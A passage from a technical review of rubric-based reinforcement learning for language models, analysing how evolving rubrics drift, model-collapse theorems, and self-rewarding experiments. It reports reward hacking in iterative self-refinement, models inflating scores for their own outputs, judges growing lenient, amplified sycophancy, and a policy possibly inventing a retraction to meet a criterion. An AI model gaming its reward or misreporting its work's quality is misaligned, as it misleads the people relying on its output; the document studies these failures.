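Exploration can go a long time without producing a mention of the retraction. If the policy mentions it in 1 percent of rollouts, a group of eight has about an 8 percent chance of containing a mention. DR Tulu's final run went through its prompts roughly 14 times, or about 112 rollouts per prompt. If the rate stayed at 1 percent, the chance of at least one mention in those 112 rollouts would be about 68 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would be about 11 percent.

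Partial credit can help. RLER's judge might give half a point to a report that calls the trial disputed, so reports' scores would differ before any report gets the whole fact right. A more direct remedy is to tell the policy what to look for. RuscaRL, a comparison method in *EvoRubrics*, puts rubric criteria into the policy's prompt and varies how many each rollout receives.

RLER's negative criteria are less useful for catching omissions that all responses share. The penalty for irrelevant Python code worked in the toy experiment because only some of the surveys contained code. If every survey in a group had contained code, the penalty would have lowered all the scores equally and canceled out. GPT-4.1 is also instructed that negative criteria should "focus on active mistakes vs missing features," which steers them away from omissions.

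Retrieved documents are a stronger safeguard. Shao and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search check the criteria. Of RLER's evolving criteria, 52 percent stated a specific fact that an answer should contain, and these claims had a factuality score of 1.00. For criteria written without retrieval, the figures were 22 percent and 0.94. Retrieval seems to make criteria more specific and more accurate.

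Retrieval does not necessarily expose an omission that all the reports share. Suppose one of the eight searches returns the retraction notice, but the report based on that search ignores it. GPT-4.1 can read the notice and write a criterion about it, but all eight reports would score zero on that criterion, so the program would delete it in the same step. A criterion about a retrieved fact stays on the active list only if at least one report, but not all of them, includes the fact. Only a persistent criterion would still be in place when a later report mentioned the notice.

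### Later answers as better answers

EvoLM's temporal contrast depends on change over time. Suppose the share of the policy's reports that end each section with a summary rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A criterion that gives 1 for these summaries and 0 otherwise has an expected margin of

0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

Only the later report has the summaries in 30 percent of pairs, and only the earlier one does in 20 percent. The two scores are equal in the rest, so the criterion earns 0.1 whether the summaries help readers or waste their time. Likewise, if the share of reports that state their uncertainty falls from 0.6 to 0.5, a criterion that rewards leaving uncertainty out also earns 0.1. Temporal contrast can therefore produce a rubric that penalizes reports for something the policy now does less often.

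If the judge's score is a weighted average of the criteria, the expected margin is the weighted average of the changes in how often reports meet them. Suppose the share of accurate reports rises by 0.05 and the share with summaries rises by 0.10. Putting all the weight on accuracy gives a reward of 0.05, splitting it evenly gives 0.075, and putting it all on summaries gives 0.10. The reward therefore favors the criterion whose share rises most. This is an approximation, because Qwen3-1.7B may not follow the weights exactly.

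EvoLM's premise that the policy improves during training may well hold, but later answers must be better often enough for a criterion that tracks quality to earn the highest reward. Suppose the later answer is better in 55 percent of pairs. A criterion that always gave 1 to the better answer and 0 to the worse one would earn 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, no more than the summaries criterion. If the later answer is better in 80 percent of pairs, the same criterion earns 0.60, far more than the summaries criterion. The argument for drift therefore fails when quality improves faster than incidental habits change. A longer interval between answers doesn't guarantee this, because it gives both quality and habits more time to change.

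Li and colleagues have some evidence that their method, EvoLM, produces real improvement. They had GPT-4.1 rank pairs of answers from two versions of DR Tulu using expert-written rubrics. Qwen3-1.7B then ranked the same pairs using EvoLM's rubrics. The rankings agreed on 58.4 percent of HealthBench pairs and 59.3 percent of pairs from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. With rubrics from Qwen3-8B without EvoLM training, agreement was 53.0 and 57.2 percent. Improvement on both would be surprising if training had taught the generator only the policy's habits.

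The gain on ResearchQA is only about two points, and guessing would score about 50 percent. The answers also came from a different policy, so the test can't show whether EvoLM's rubrics favor its own policy's habits. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from temporal contrast, because the paper's table of ablations (runs that change one design choice at a time) marks temporal contrast alone as the main configuration, not the mix of all three methods.

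### How far the feedback can go

Suppose the first rise in summaries, from 0.5 to 0.6, was an accident. The generator adds a criterion for them, and each policy phase then doubles the odds that a report includes them:

| Rubric phase | Earlier share | Current share | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.066 |
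| 5 | 0.923 | 0.960 | 0.037 |
| 6 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.020 |

By the second phase the criterion looks more useful than in the first, but only because training on it has produced more summaries. After that the margin shrinks, since the share of reports with summaries can't exceed 1. The pressure from GRPO also fades. At a share of 0.98, every report has a summary in about 85 percent of groups of eight, and in those groups the criterion has no effect on the advantages.

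The feedback on any one habit therefore stops without intervention, but the habit remains. Nearly every report now has the summaries, so the generator proposes criteria for whatever else is changing. Drift of this kind would produce a series of small habits rather than one that keeps growing. Length might be an exception, because each new rubric can reward even longer reports. The process never starts if the generator doesn't propose the criterion, the judge can't recognize the feature, or something more valuable is changing faster.

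A separate judge does not break this loop, because it applies the criterion it receives. It can deny credit for summaries that aren't there, but RLER's judge prompt reads, "Judge only the specified aspect(s), not any other qualities of the answer." Even a flawless judge would produce exactly the margins in the table. The judge's independence matters more when a criterion is vague, such as "weighs the evidence well," because the judge then has to supply part of the standard.

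Another possible brake is the KL penalty, which charges a model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model. *ARCO* (2026), which trains multi-step agents and a rubric model on the same rollouts, applies such a penalty to both. How much it restrains drift depends on its coefficient, β. For a single yes-or-no feature that raises the reward by m, the best trade-off between reward and penalty satisfies

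final odds = starting odds × exp(m / β)

With m = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a feature that starts in half of all reports ends up in about 73 percent of them. DR Tulu, EvoLM and RACE use β = 0.001, which with the same m would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰. No real run would get that far, because training takes small steps and stops early, and GRPO's rescaling changes the effective value of m. But at β = 0.001 the penalty does little to stop a habit that raises the reward.

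The theory behind EvoLM uses a far stronger penalty on the rubric generator than training does in practice. It sets the coefficient to 1 and uses the logarithm of the preference probability as the reward. Since the judge's scores lie between 0 and 1, that reward can differ by at most 1 between the best and worst possible rubrics. The ideal generator would therefore change the starting odds between them by a factor of no more than e, or about 2.7. The much smaller coefficient used in practice lets training move the generator much further from its starting point than the derivation supports.

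A strong penalty can also preserve the blind spot if the starting model already has it. If that model never checks for retractions, keeping the policy close to it makes new habits less likely but also makes it harder for the policy to learn to check.

### Orderings inherited from an older rubric

RACE stores two answers as an older rubric ranked them and penalizes a new rubric for reversing their order. The pseudocode in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* picks the answers with the highest and lowest scores. An equation in the main text appears to use the minimum for both, which would put the worst answer first and make the stored gap zero or negative. This is presumably a misprint, since the rest of the method makes sense only with the pseudocode's version.

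Suppose the old rubric gave report A, which has tidy summaries, 0.84, and report B, which mentions the retraction, 0.82. The stored gap is 0.02, and RACE divides by 0.05 instead because that is the minimum. Three new rubrics might then earn these rewards:

| New rubric | Score for A | Score for B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a criterion about the retraction | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 / 0.05 = −4, limited to −1 |
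| Cannot separate the reports | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Asks for crisper summaries | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 |

The rubric that captures the important difference gets the lowest possible reward, and the one that sharpens a trivial preference gets the highest. If the stored gap had been 0.30, the same two rubrics would have earned about −0.67 and 0.17. Dividing by the old gap therefore penalizes a reversal most where the old rubric separated the two answers least.

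It is hard to tell how often this happens. The paper reports that only 5.23 percent of stored gaps were below 0.025, and that 12.19 percent of rewards reached a limit. Stored gaps can be larger partly because a group may fail RACE's test for having many ties, even when its best and worst scores are far apart. If seven answers score 0.90 and one scores 0.60, 21 of the 28 pairs are tied. The group fails, but RACE stores a gap of 0.30, and the eighth answer's lower score under the old rubric may have been justified.

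However, all eight answers received identical scores in 24.5 percent of the policy groups the paper analyzed. Under RACE's rules, such a group enters the pool with a gap of zero unless its answers are nearly the same in both wording and meaning. Even eight identical answers would normally pass the wording test as varied, because about one in eight of their three-word sequences would be distinct, and the listed threshold is one in twenty. Near-ties should therefore make up much more than 5 percent of the pool. The 24.5 and 5 percent figures both come from subsamples, which may explain the discrepancy.

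Exact ties add noise to training but don't push it in any direction if a fixed rule breaks them by picking the first answer in a randomly ordered list. The choice is then unrelated to summaries or retractions, so neither criterion gains over many pairs. Drift requires the old rubric to consistently favor a habit.

Suppose the old ordering is right in 60 percent of pairs, and every new gap is large enough to reach the limit. A new rubric that reproduces the old ordering earns 1 on average, while one that always prefers the better answer earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the old ordering is right in 95 percent of pairs, the second rubric earns 0.9, so the incentive to copy old mistakes is much smaller. Exact copying is also difficult because the generator gets only the prompt, not the old rubric. But the generator shares its weights with the model that wrote the old rubric, so it may well repeat the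 same preferences anyway.

### Improvement measured by the rubric under test

EvoLM's rubric-conditioned pairs and the self-supervised variant of EvoRubrics both favor criteria that the policy can follow on request. If the policy writes section summaries in 90 percent of reports when a rubric includes them as a criterion and in 60 percent otherwise, another rubric with the same criterion has an expected margin of 0.3 in EvoLM.

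In the EvoRubrics variant, the gain for a single criterion is the share of answers that meet it on request minus the share that meet it unprompted. Suppose one answer in a group of four, the size EvoRubrics uses, has section summaries at first and all four have them after revision. The gain is 0.75 and the discrimination term is 0.43, for a total of 1.18 if both count equally. A criterion about a retraction should earn 0 on both terms if the policy has no information about that retraction. The policy may also invent a retraction to meet the criterion, and a judge without access to the literature might accept it.

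The result is different if the policy has learned about the retraction but doesn't mention it. None of the original answers meets the criterion, so its discrimination term is 0, but all four revisions do, so the gain is 1. The self-supervised variant can therefore reward a criterion that RLER's variance rule would delete, and can fix a blind spot in the criteria. It doesn't fix the blind spot in exploration, because GRPO trains the policy on the original answers, not the revisions. All four originals fail the new criterion, so it cancels out when GRPO compares their scores.

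*EvoRubrics* acknowledges that training both roles from the same base model may amplify shared biases or spurious preferences. The full version guards against this by using the physicians' rubric, but only on the points that rubric covers. If the physicians' rubric doesn't mention retractions, a generated criterion about them gets no credit for the improvement it produces and may lower the generated rubric's similarity rating.

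## Mathematical results on models trained on their own outputs

Determining where a training loop ends up takes more than tracing its selection rule for a few rounds. Researchers have proved the long-run outcome for simpler loops, in which each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's outputs. Some of these loops lose nearly all variety in their outputs, while others stay stable. None of the proofs covers rubrics, so their relevance to rubric training depends on whether it meets their assumptions.

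### Learning from unselected samples

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the training sets of later models, which then represent the original distribution less accurately. Rare outputs disappear first. Eventually the outputs have little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

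The simplest case is a bell curve. Draw n samples from it, fit a new bell curve to them, draw n samples from the new curve, and repeat. The plain maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n, so after t generations

expected variance = starting variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, about 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 generations.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that when a Gaussian is repeatedly refitted to n of its own samples, its variance falls to zero with probability 1. This happens even though their variance estimator divides by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. The variance shrinks in most runs, but a few runs with very high variance keep the average constant. For n = 100, the median variance after 100 generations is about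 36 percent of the original with this estimator and 13 percent with the one that divides by n. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore warns that an average over infinitely many runs can miss a collapse that nearly every individual run undergoes.

Collapse of this kind can be slow. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove that the time it takes grows roughly in proportion to n. They also show that a word's survival depends on how often it occurred in the original data. A word that occurred 10 times has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 10 generations and at least a 9 percent chance of surviving 100.

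Resampling, however, does not systematically raise or lower a claim's frequency. If 2 percent of reports on intermittent fasting mention that a key trial was retracted, and a model learns repeatedly from only random samples of its own reports, then in 2 percent of runs every report will eventually mention the retraction, and in the other 98 percent none will. The same odds would apply to a false statement that started at 2 percent, because resampling does not depend on whether a statement is true.

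### Replacing and accumulating data

The bell-curve example discards the old data at every step. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's outputs to them. Their proof concerns linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d input features, each generation adds T data points, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². The test error after n generations is

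replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the accumulated data and its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its initial value if new data replaces the old and 1.63 times if it accumulates. Without the original data, the error grows without limit, though only logarithmically, even if each generation trains on a larger set of synthetic data than the last.

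Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in small language models trained on children's stories. Loss on real stories rose from one generation to the next when each model's outputs replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the outputs were added to it. For a model that generates images of faces, accumulating data only slowed the deterioration.

*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a later, less reassuring result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from generalizing better as training data grow. This is consistent with the regression result, because an error can stay below a fixed limit without continuing to fall.

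Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derive a similar ceiling for bias. Their dataset gains m examples labeled by people and k labeled by the current model in each round. If a trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, the total amplification stays below

(m + k) / m × δ

With four model labels for every human label, the limit is 5δ. δ stays small only if the model reproduces the proportions in its data. Suppose two thirds of a set of indistinguishable photos show nurses and the rest show doctors. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses preserves the proportion, while one that always picks the likelier label labels them all as nurses. GRPO is closer to the second model because it aims to make high-scoring rollouts more common than they were, so the 5δ limit is not very reassuring for rubric training.

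### Selection by a fixed reward

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, add selection to the loop. The model produces K candidates, a selector picks one with a probability that rises with its reward r, and the next model learns from the selected outputs. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and learns it exactly. As K grows, each round approaches

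new probability of x = old probability of x × exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over current outputs)

Suppose a report earns 1 for mentioning the retraction and 0 otherwise. Each round multiplies the odds of a mention by e, or about 2.7, so the share of reports that mention it would rise from 2 percent to 53 percent after four rounds. Selection can improve the reports because it brings in information that random resampling lacks. Selection would spread section summaries equally fast if those earned the point.

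Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round in which rewards differ, by at least

(K − 1) / K × (variance of exp(r)) / exp(highest reward)

The process ends when all outputs earn the highest reward available at the start. The reward then has zero variance, but the outputs can still differ, because the top-scoring outputs keep their original proportions relative to one another. If the reward depends only on whether a report mentions the retraction, the final reports can vary in structure and tone as much as the original reports that mentioned it. With a finite number of samples, resampling alone would slowly remove this remaining variety.

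Variety can also decrease when the reward doesn't explicitly measure it. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures that a classifier labeled with high confidence. The reward didn't explicitly favor any type of object, but the classifier was more confident about some types than others, and the generator's output became increasingly uneven across types. A rubric that rewards clarity could likewise favor topics that are easy to explain.

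Mixing reference data into each round limits the change. Let λ be the ratio of selected outputs to reference data. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference distribution, the distance that a KL penalty also measures, never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

This guarantee holds only if selected outputs make up less than half of the training data with two candidates, or less than a quarter with four. The average of exp(r) still ends up above its starting value. In the image experiment, when selected outputs made up one third of the mixture, the types of object stayed roughly balanced while the reward rose.

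Ferbach and colleagues point out that using samples from the initial model as reference data, instead of real data, also stabilizes the loop. The loop then stays close to the initial model, including its errors.

### Selection by a faulty reward

A judge or rubric that makes mistakes can still help for a while. Suppose a filter accepts 90 percent of sound reports, 30 percent of plainly unsound ones, and 95 percent of unsound ones with impressive formatting. If these make up 60, 39 and 1 percent of the initial reports, respectively, and each generation learns only from accepted reports, the share of sound reports rises to 98 percent after five generations. But the filter accepts the impressively formatted unsound reports slightly more often than the sound ones, so they overtake the sound ones after 76 generations and make up 79 percent of the total after 100.

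These figures are invented, but the pattern follows from the theorem by Ferbach and colleagues, with acceptance rates in place of exp(r). Random mistakes that affect every kind of report equally only slow the loop, but consistent mistakes in favor of one kind can determine the outcome, even if that kind is very rare at the start. Early improvement on an independent test is therefore weak evidence of how a much longer run will end.

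Adding real data doesn't necessarily solve the problem of a bad selector, because it dilutes the effect of the wrong choices without correcting the rule that makes them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes experiments in which an attacker manipulated some of the selections. Mixing in real images pulled the outputs back toward the real distribution, but a limited amount failed to protect the model.

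### Preferences that follow the model

So far the reward has stayed fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let it change, which makes their loop the closest match to self-referential drift. They have in mind people whose tastes adapt to what a model shows them. Each output has a list of features, and its reward measures how well those features align with the current preference. After each round,

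new preference = (1 − a) × old preference + a × average features of the new outputs

where a is the speed of adaptation. With a rubric in place of the preference, this equation describes criteria that move toward the policy's habits.

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the loop can lock in to any single output, provided no other output has the same features. They write that even a slight advantage eventually wins, but their convergence theorem doesn't prove this, because it covers only starting points already close to lock-in. If different outputs have no features in common, the theorem requires that the winning output already account for more than seven eighths of what the model produces, and that the preference already be close to that output's features.

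The main experiment doesn't fill this gap. When the initial preference was entirely for airplanes, the share of airplanes in an image generator's output rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats led to cats. But a was only 0.01, so about 82 percent of the original preference remained after 20 rounds. A fixed preference would have produced much the same result.

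With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same endpoint wherever it starts. The proof requires the share of selected outputs to be very small, below one sixth even if the selectors are almost indifferent and below about one ten-billionth for the strength of preference in the main experiments. Wei and colleagues used a share of 10 percent, and the object types stayed close to balanced from both starting points. The experiment therefore supports stability at much larger shares than the theorem covers.

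The choice of reference data also mattered. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four object types to make up at least 8 percent of the output. When half the mixture was reference data drawn evenly from all ten types, each of the four made up between 5.9 and 7.7 percent. All four stayed above 8 percent when only a third of the mixture was reference data, chosen to include more of the types at risk. These results come from single runs, but they suggest that a few criteria covering things the policy tends to omit, such as retractions, could help more than a longer general rubric.

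### A model's own probability as the reward

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, in which a model repeatedly trains on rewards that it gives its own answers. Their conclusion sounds like a direct reply to worries about drift: repeated training overcomes a poor starting model. But the reward in their proof is

r(y) = log π(y | x)

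the logarithm of the probability that the current model π assigns to answer y for prompt x. The best answer is by definition the one the model already considers most likely.

An exact update raises every probability to the same power, which is greater than 1, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, squaring and rescaling gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and a second round gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The order of the answers never changes, and the most likely one gains probability each round, even if it relies on a retracted trial.

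The main theorem concerns how often the final model gives its own favorite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n examples each, that share of prompts is at most about

1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the initial model's probability for its most likely answer. It is large when the initial model gives low probability even to its most likely answers. The constant c is the lowest probability of the most likely answer across all prompts and rounds, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers. The theorem also assumes that the ideal updated model lies within the class being trained, and that the regularization coefficient shrinks as n grows. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors.

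Fu and colleagues emphasize that the κ₀ term shrinks exponentially as T increases. However, c covers every round including the start, so κ₀ can never be larger than 1/c. The vanishing term is therefore never larger than the remaining one, and extra rounds can cut the expression in brackets by at most half. An unsure initial model also makes c small, and extra rounds don't remove that part of the penalty.

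For long reports, the bound is informative only with an impractically large number of examples. If the most likely next token has a probability of at most 0.9 at each of 1,000 steps, the most likely complete report has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁵.

Written criteria differ from this reward because they can reverse the model's own ranking. For example, a criterion about the retraction can give the top score to an answer that the policy produces only 2 percent of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover that case, but it becomes relevant if the criteria drift until they mostly reward what the policy was already likely to write. Researchers could check for this drift by comparing rubric scores with answer probabilities from a policy saved before the rubric was written. The current policy would be a poor choice for this comparison because successful training on any rubric makes high-scoring answers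 more likely.

### Where the analogy with rubrics holds

| | Resampling | Selection by a reward | Rubric training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model, refitted to its own samples | The model, refitted to selected samples | The policy, and the criteria or their generator |
| What gives a direction | Nothing | The reward | The criteria and the judge |
| What plays the part of real data | The original dataset | Reference data mixed into training | Reference answers, expert rubrics, persistent criteria, retrieved documents |

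RLER, OnlineRubrics and CARE do not refit the rubric generator, so it loses no knowledge during training and has no counterpart to the sampling error that shrinks the bell curve. EvoLM and RACE train the generator on rewards for its rubrics instead of on copies of earlier rubrics. Model collapse in the strict sense therefore does not describe any of these systems well.

Selection by a reward resembles GRPO much more closely than resampling does, because GRPO also favors outputs with higher rewards and removes the differences that the reward can detect. A rubric loop can therefore improve where resampling can't, as long as the generator, the judge or the retrieved documents add correct information. DR Tulu's improvement on outside benchmarks is consistent with this. The mathematics predicts that outputs will narrow around whatever the criteria reward, whether or not that is good.

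The analogy is weakest for real data. In the theorems, the model trains on real data, which restores outputs that the loop has lost. An anchor in a rubric only scores what the policy writes. If every sampled report omits the retraction, they all get the same score on an expert criterion about it, and the criterion cancels out under GRPO. Training on a single reference report that mentions the retraction would directly teach the policy to mention it. An expert rubric by itself therefore gives less protection than the theorems establish for mixing in real data. A KL penalty is closer to real data because it acts on the policy's probabilities, but it usually pulls the policy toward its own starting point.

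The accumulation result also doesn't apply directly to RLER and OnlineRubrics. RLER's persistent criteria resemble the original data that Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep, but its active criteria and the new ones in OnlineRubrics may not last. If the policy later returns to an old fault, the criterion that penalized it may be gone. Keeping every old criterion would prevent this, but it would also keep criteria derived from the policy's early habits.

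### Traits under repeated fine-tuning

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* ("idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to particular habits in real language models, a question that proofs about bell curves and idealized selectors don't answer. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and then trained them on their own outputs for several cycles. GPT-4o-mini rated each trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the rating was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

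In most runs with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the trait stayed level or faded. When the models learned from free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. In chat training, a run with 24 initial examples amplified superstitious optimism, but in a run with 26 the trait nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. Repeating an amplifying run from the same first model with new random seeds reproduced the amplification in 0 of 10 attempts for superstitious optimism and 5 of 10 for sycophancy. When traits grew, the text usually became less coherent, and some models ended up writing almost only emojis.

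Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They labeled answers from the latest model as preferred and answers from the initial model as rejected, then continued training from the latest model. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings. Coherence ratings mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model instead.

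This is the most relevant result for EvoLM, whose temporal contrast also treats later answers as better than earlier ones. Like the DPO runs, EvoLM never resets its policy to the starting weights. But DPO pushes the model directly toward its recent answers, while EvoLM first has to express the difference between later and earlier answers as a written criterion. A habit that is hard to describe may be lost at that step, but one that is easy to describe, such as adding section summaries, could remain.

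The experiments are also small, with only 12 evaluation questions per trait, and Roe and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to large-scale pretraining. They cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who proved that initial biases grow in a model of repeated learning and confirmed this for answer length with DPO. Length is one of the easiest habits for a rubric to reward by accident, for instance through criteria about completeness.

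The lock-in hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues (2025) adds people to the loop. As Roe and colleagues describe it, models absorb beliefs from their training data and pass them on to users, whose writing then carries those beliefs into the next training set. Qiu and colleagues examined past changes of model and simulated the loop with models that learned from text in their prompts, without weight updates. If the hypothesis is right, human judgments would be a less independent check on models than they seem. For example, experts who have read many polished AI reports might come to expect section summaries too and write them into their rubrics.

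## Experiments in which models score their own answers

Researchers have tested how soon a real language model goes wrong when it supplies its own reward, and what goes wrong first, neither of which can be determined from proofs about idealized loops. These tests run over repeated rounds, usually with one fixed scoring prompt or a vote instead of a changing rubric.

### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B write answers, grade them and learn from its own grades. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, but they kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as human raters did. Llama 2 then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and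 lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model repeated the process.

| | Human data only | After one self-rewarding round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

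Answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain some of the rise in win rate. The improvement in judging is more reassuring, but most of it came from human data. Training on the 1,630 grading examples raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1 to 78.7 percent, and the two self-rewarding rounds added 3 points. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to saturate in realistic settings, but they didn't run the loop long enough to find out when.

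The scoring prompt was already a small rubric, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. To earn the fourth point, an answer had to be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective," so people can write a preference for a model's manner into the criteria without any feedback loop. The wording of the prompt also mattered more than the training. With a different five-point prompt, the model agreed with human rankings only 26.6 percent of the time before training on the grading examples, which is well below chance, perhaps because tied scores counted as misses. Systems that rewrite their criteria during training change this kind of wording, and one bad rewrite could undo several rounds of improvement.

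### Higher scores for the same quality

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that also trains the model as a judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered prompts, scored its answers, and then acted as a "meta-judge" that compared two of its own judgments of the same answer. The preferred judgments became training data for the first two of four rounds. To keep answers from getting longer, the procedure chose the shortest answer among those with similar high scores. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control.

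Meanwhile, the judge became more lenient. Its average score for answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of training, although that model had not changed. The meta-judge seems to have caused this. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last.

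The scoring prompt stayed the same throughout, so this is an example of what Shan and Shao call semantic drift. GRPO would cancel a uniform increase in scores, but not their crowding near the top of the scale, which narrows the score gap between good and mediocre answers. EvoLM and RACE avoid this particular problem by freezing the judge and rewarding rubrics that separate answers.

Separating answers that are about equally good can cause problems. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) report in *CREAM* that the gains from self-rewarding may fade after several rounds in models with about 7 billion parameters. They suspect that the models learn from arbitrary preferences between similar answers and that the resulting bias accumulates. CREAM therefore compares the current model's rankings with those of the previous round's model and gives preferences less weight when the two disagree. By contrast,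 RACE rewards new rubrics for widening narrow gaps between answers. CREAM's check can't catch a habit that both models favor, because their rankings would agree.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that preferred and rejected answers became more alike during self-rewarding. The gap between their scores, as measured by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. To counter this, they took the rejected answer from the initial model whenever its worst answer scored below the current model's worst, and looked for better preferred answers from a briefly trained successor. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way had a win rate of 29.44 percent on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 19.69 percent for ordinary self-rewarding. The result gives some support to EvoLM's temporal contrast, since old answers made useful bad examples, but EvoLM treats the older answer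 as worse without comparing the scores.

### Self-refinement

In self-refinement, a model criticizes and revises its own answer without any change to its weights, so errors in self-scoring can't be a product of training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran ten rounds of this on translations into English. The scale runs from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, with 1 point off for a minor error and 5 for a major one. For translations from Yoruba, a graduate student rated 50 outputs per model from the start and from the tenth round:

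| Model | Own score, start | Own score, round 10 | Human score, start | Human score, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 | −0.52 | −15.0 | −15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 | −0.03 | −22.2 | −21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 | −0.72 | −17.3 | −18.3 |

GPT-4 overrated itself by about 8 points at the start and 14.6 at the end. The human ratings show that ten rounds of revision did not make the translations more accurate. BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference, also showed no real improvement for GPT-4 or Gemini. The procedure keeps a revision only if the model scores it higher than the previous version, so random variation in scoring would by itself produce some of the rise in self-scores.

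The revisions did become more fluent, according to another automatic metric. Xu and colleagues also had the models paraphrase another system's translations. The paraphrases were less accurate, but the models rated them as improvements. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can rate text more highly because it is in the model's own style.

The prompts for self-scoring listed explicit types of error, such as mistranslation and omission, so written criteria alone didn't solve the problem. In one example, GPT-4 turned "4-month-old mice" into "four rats" and gave its second revision a perfect score, while the human score was −11. Xu and colleagues then supplied feedback from a model that could read the reference translation and gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. After two revisions with this feedback, GPT-4 translated the phrase correctly and the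 human score was −1. A criterion such as "translates every phrase accurately" would have relied on the judge to notice the mistake, but one drawn from the reference could have included the age of the mice. CARE's reference answers are useful for the same reason, if they are correct.

GPT-3.5 overrated its own answers even when the requirement was easy to check. When asked to write texts containing about 30 given words, it included all of them in about 2 percent of texts at first and about 20 percent by the fifth round. Its own estimate of its coverage rose much faster.

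In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the same model to revise and score 23 college application essays. The model revised each essay five times under a human-written rubric covering conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. Three people then rated each version on the same rubric, and nobody rated two versions from the same series of revisions. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores started near the human ones but climbed well above them, and the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-4 also gave higher scores than the human raters did, but the human scores were rising by the end.

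For GPT-3.5, the divergence appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier versions, and it was larger with three versions than with one. When they saw different numbers, the divergence was not statistically significant. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without any history gave scores close to the human ones. Rubric systems such as RLER score a finished rollout without showing the judge earlier revisions, so they lack the shared history that mattered most in this experiment.

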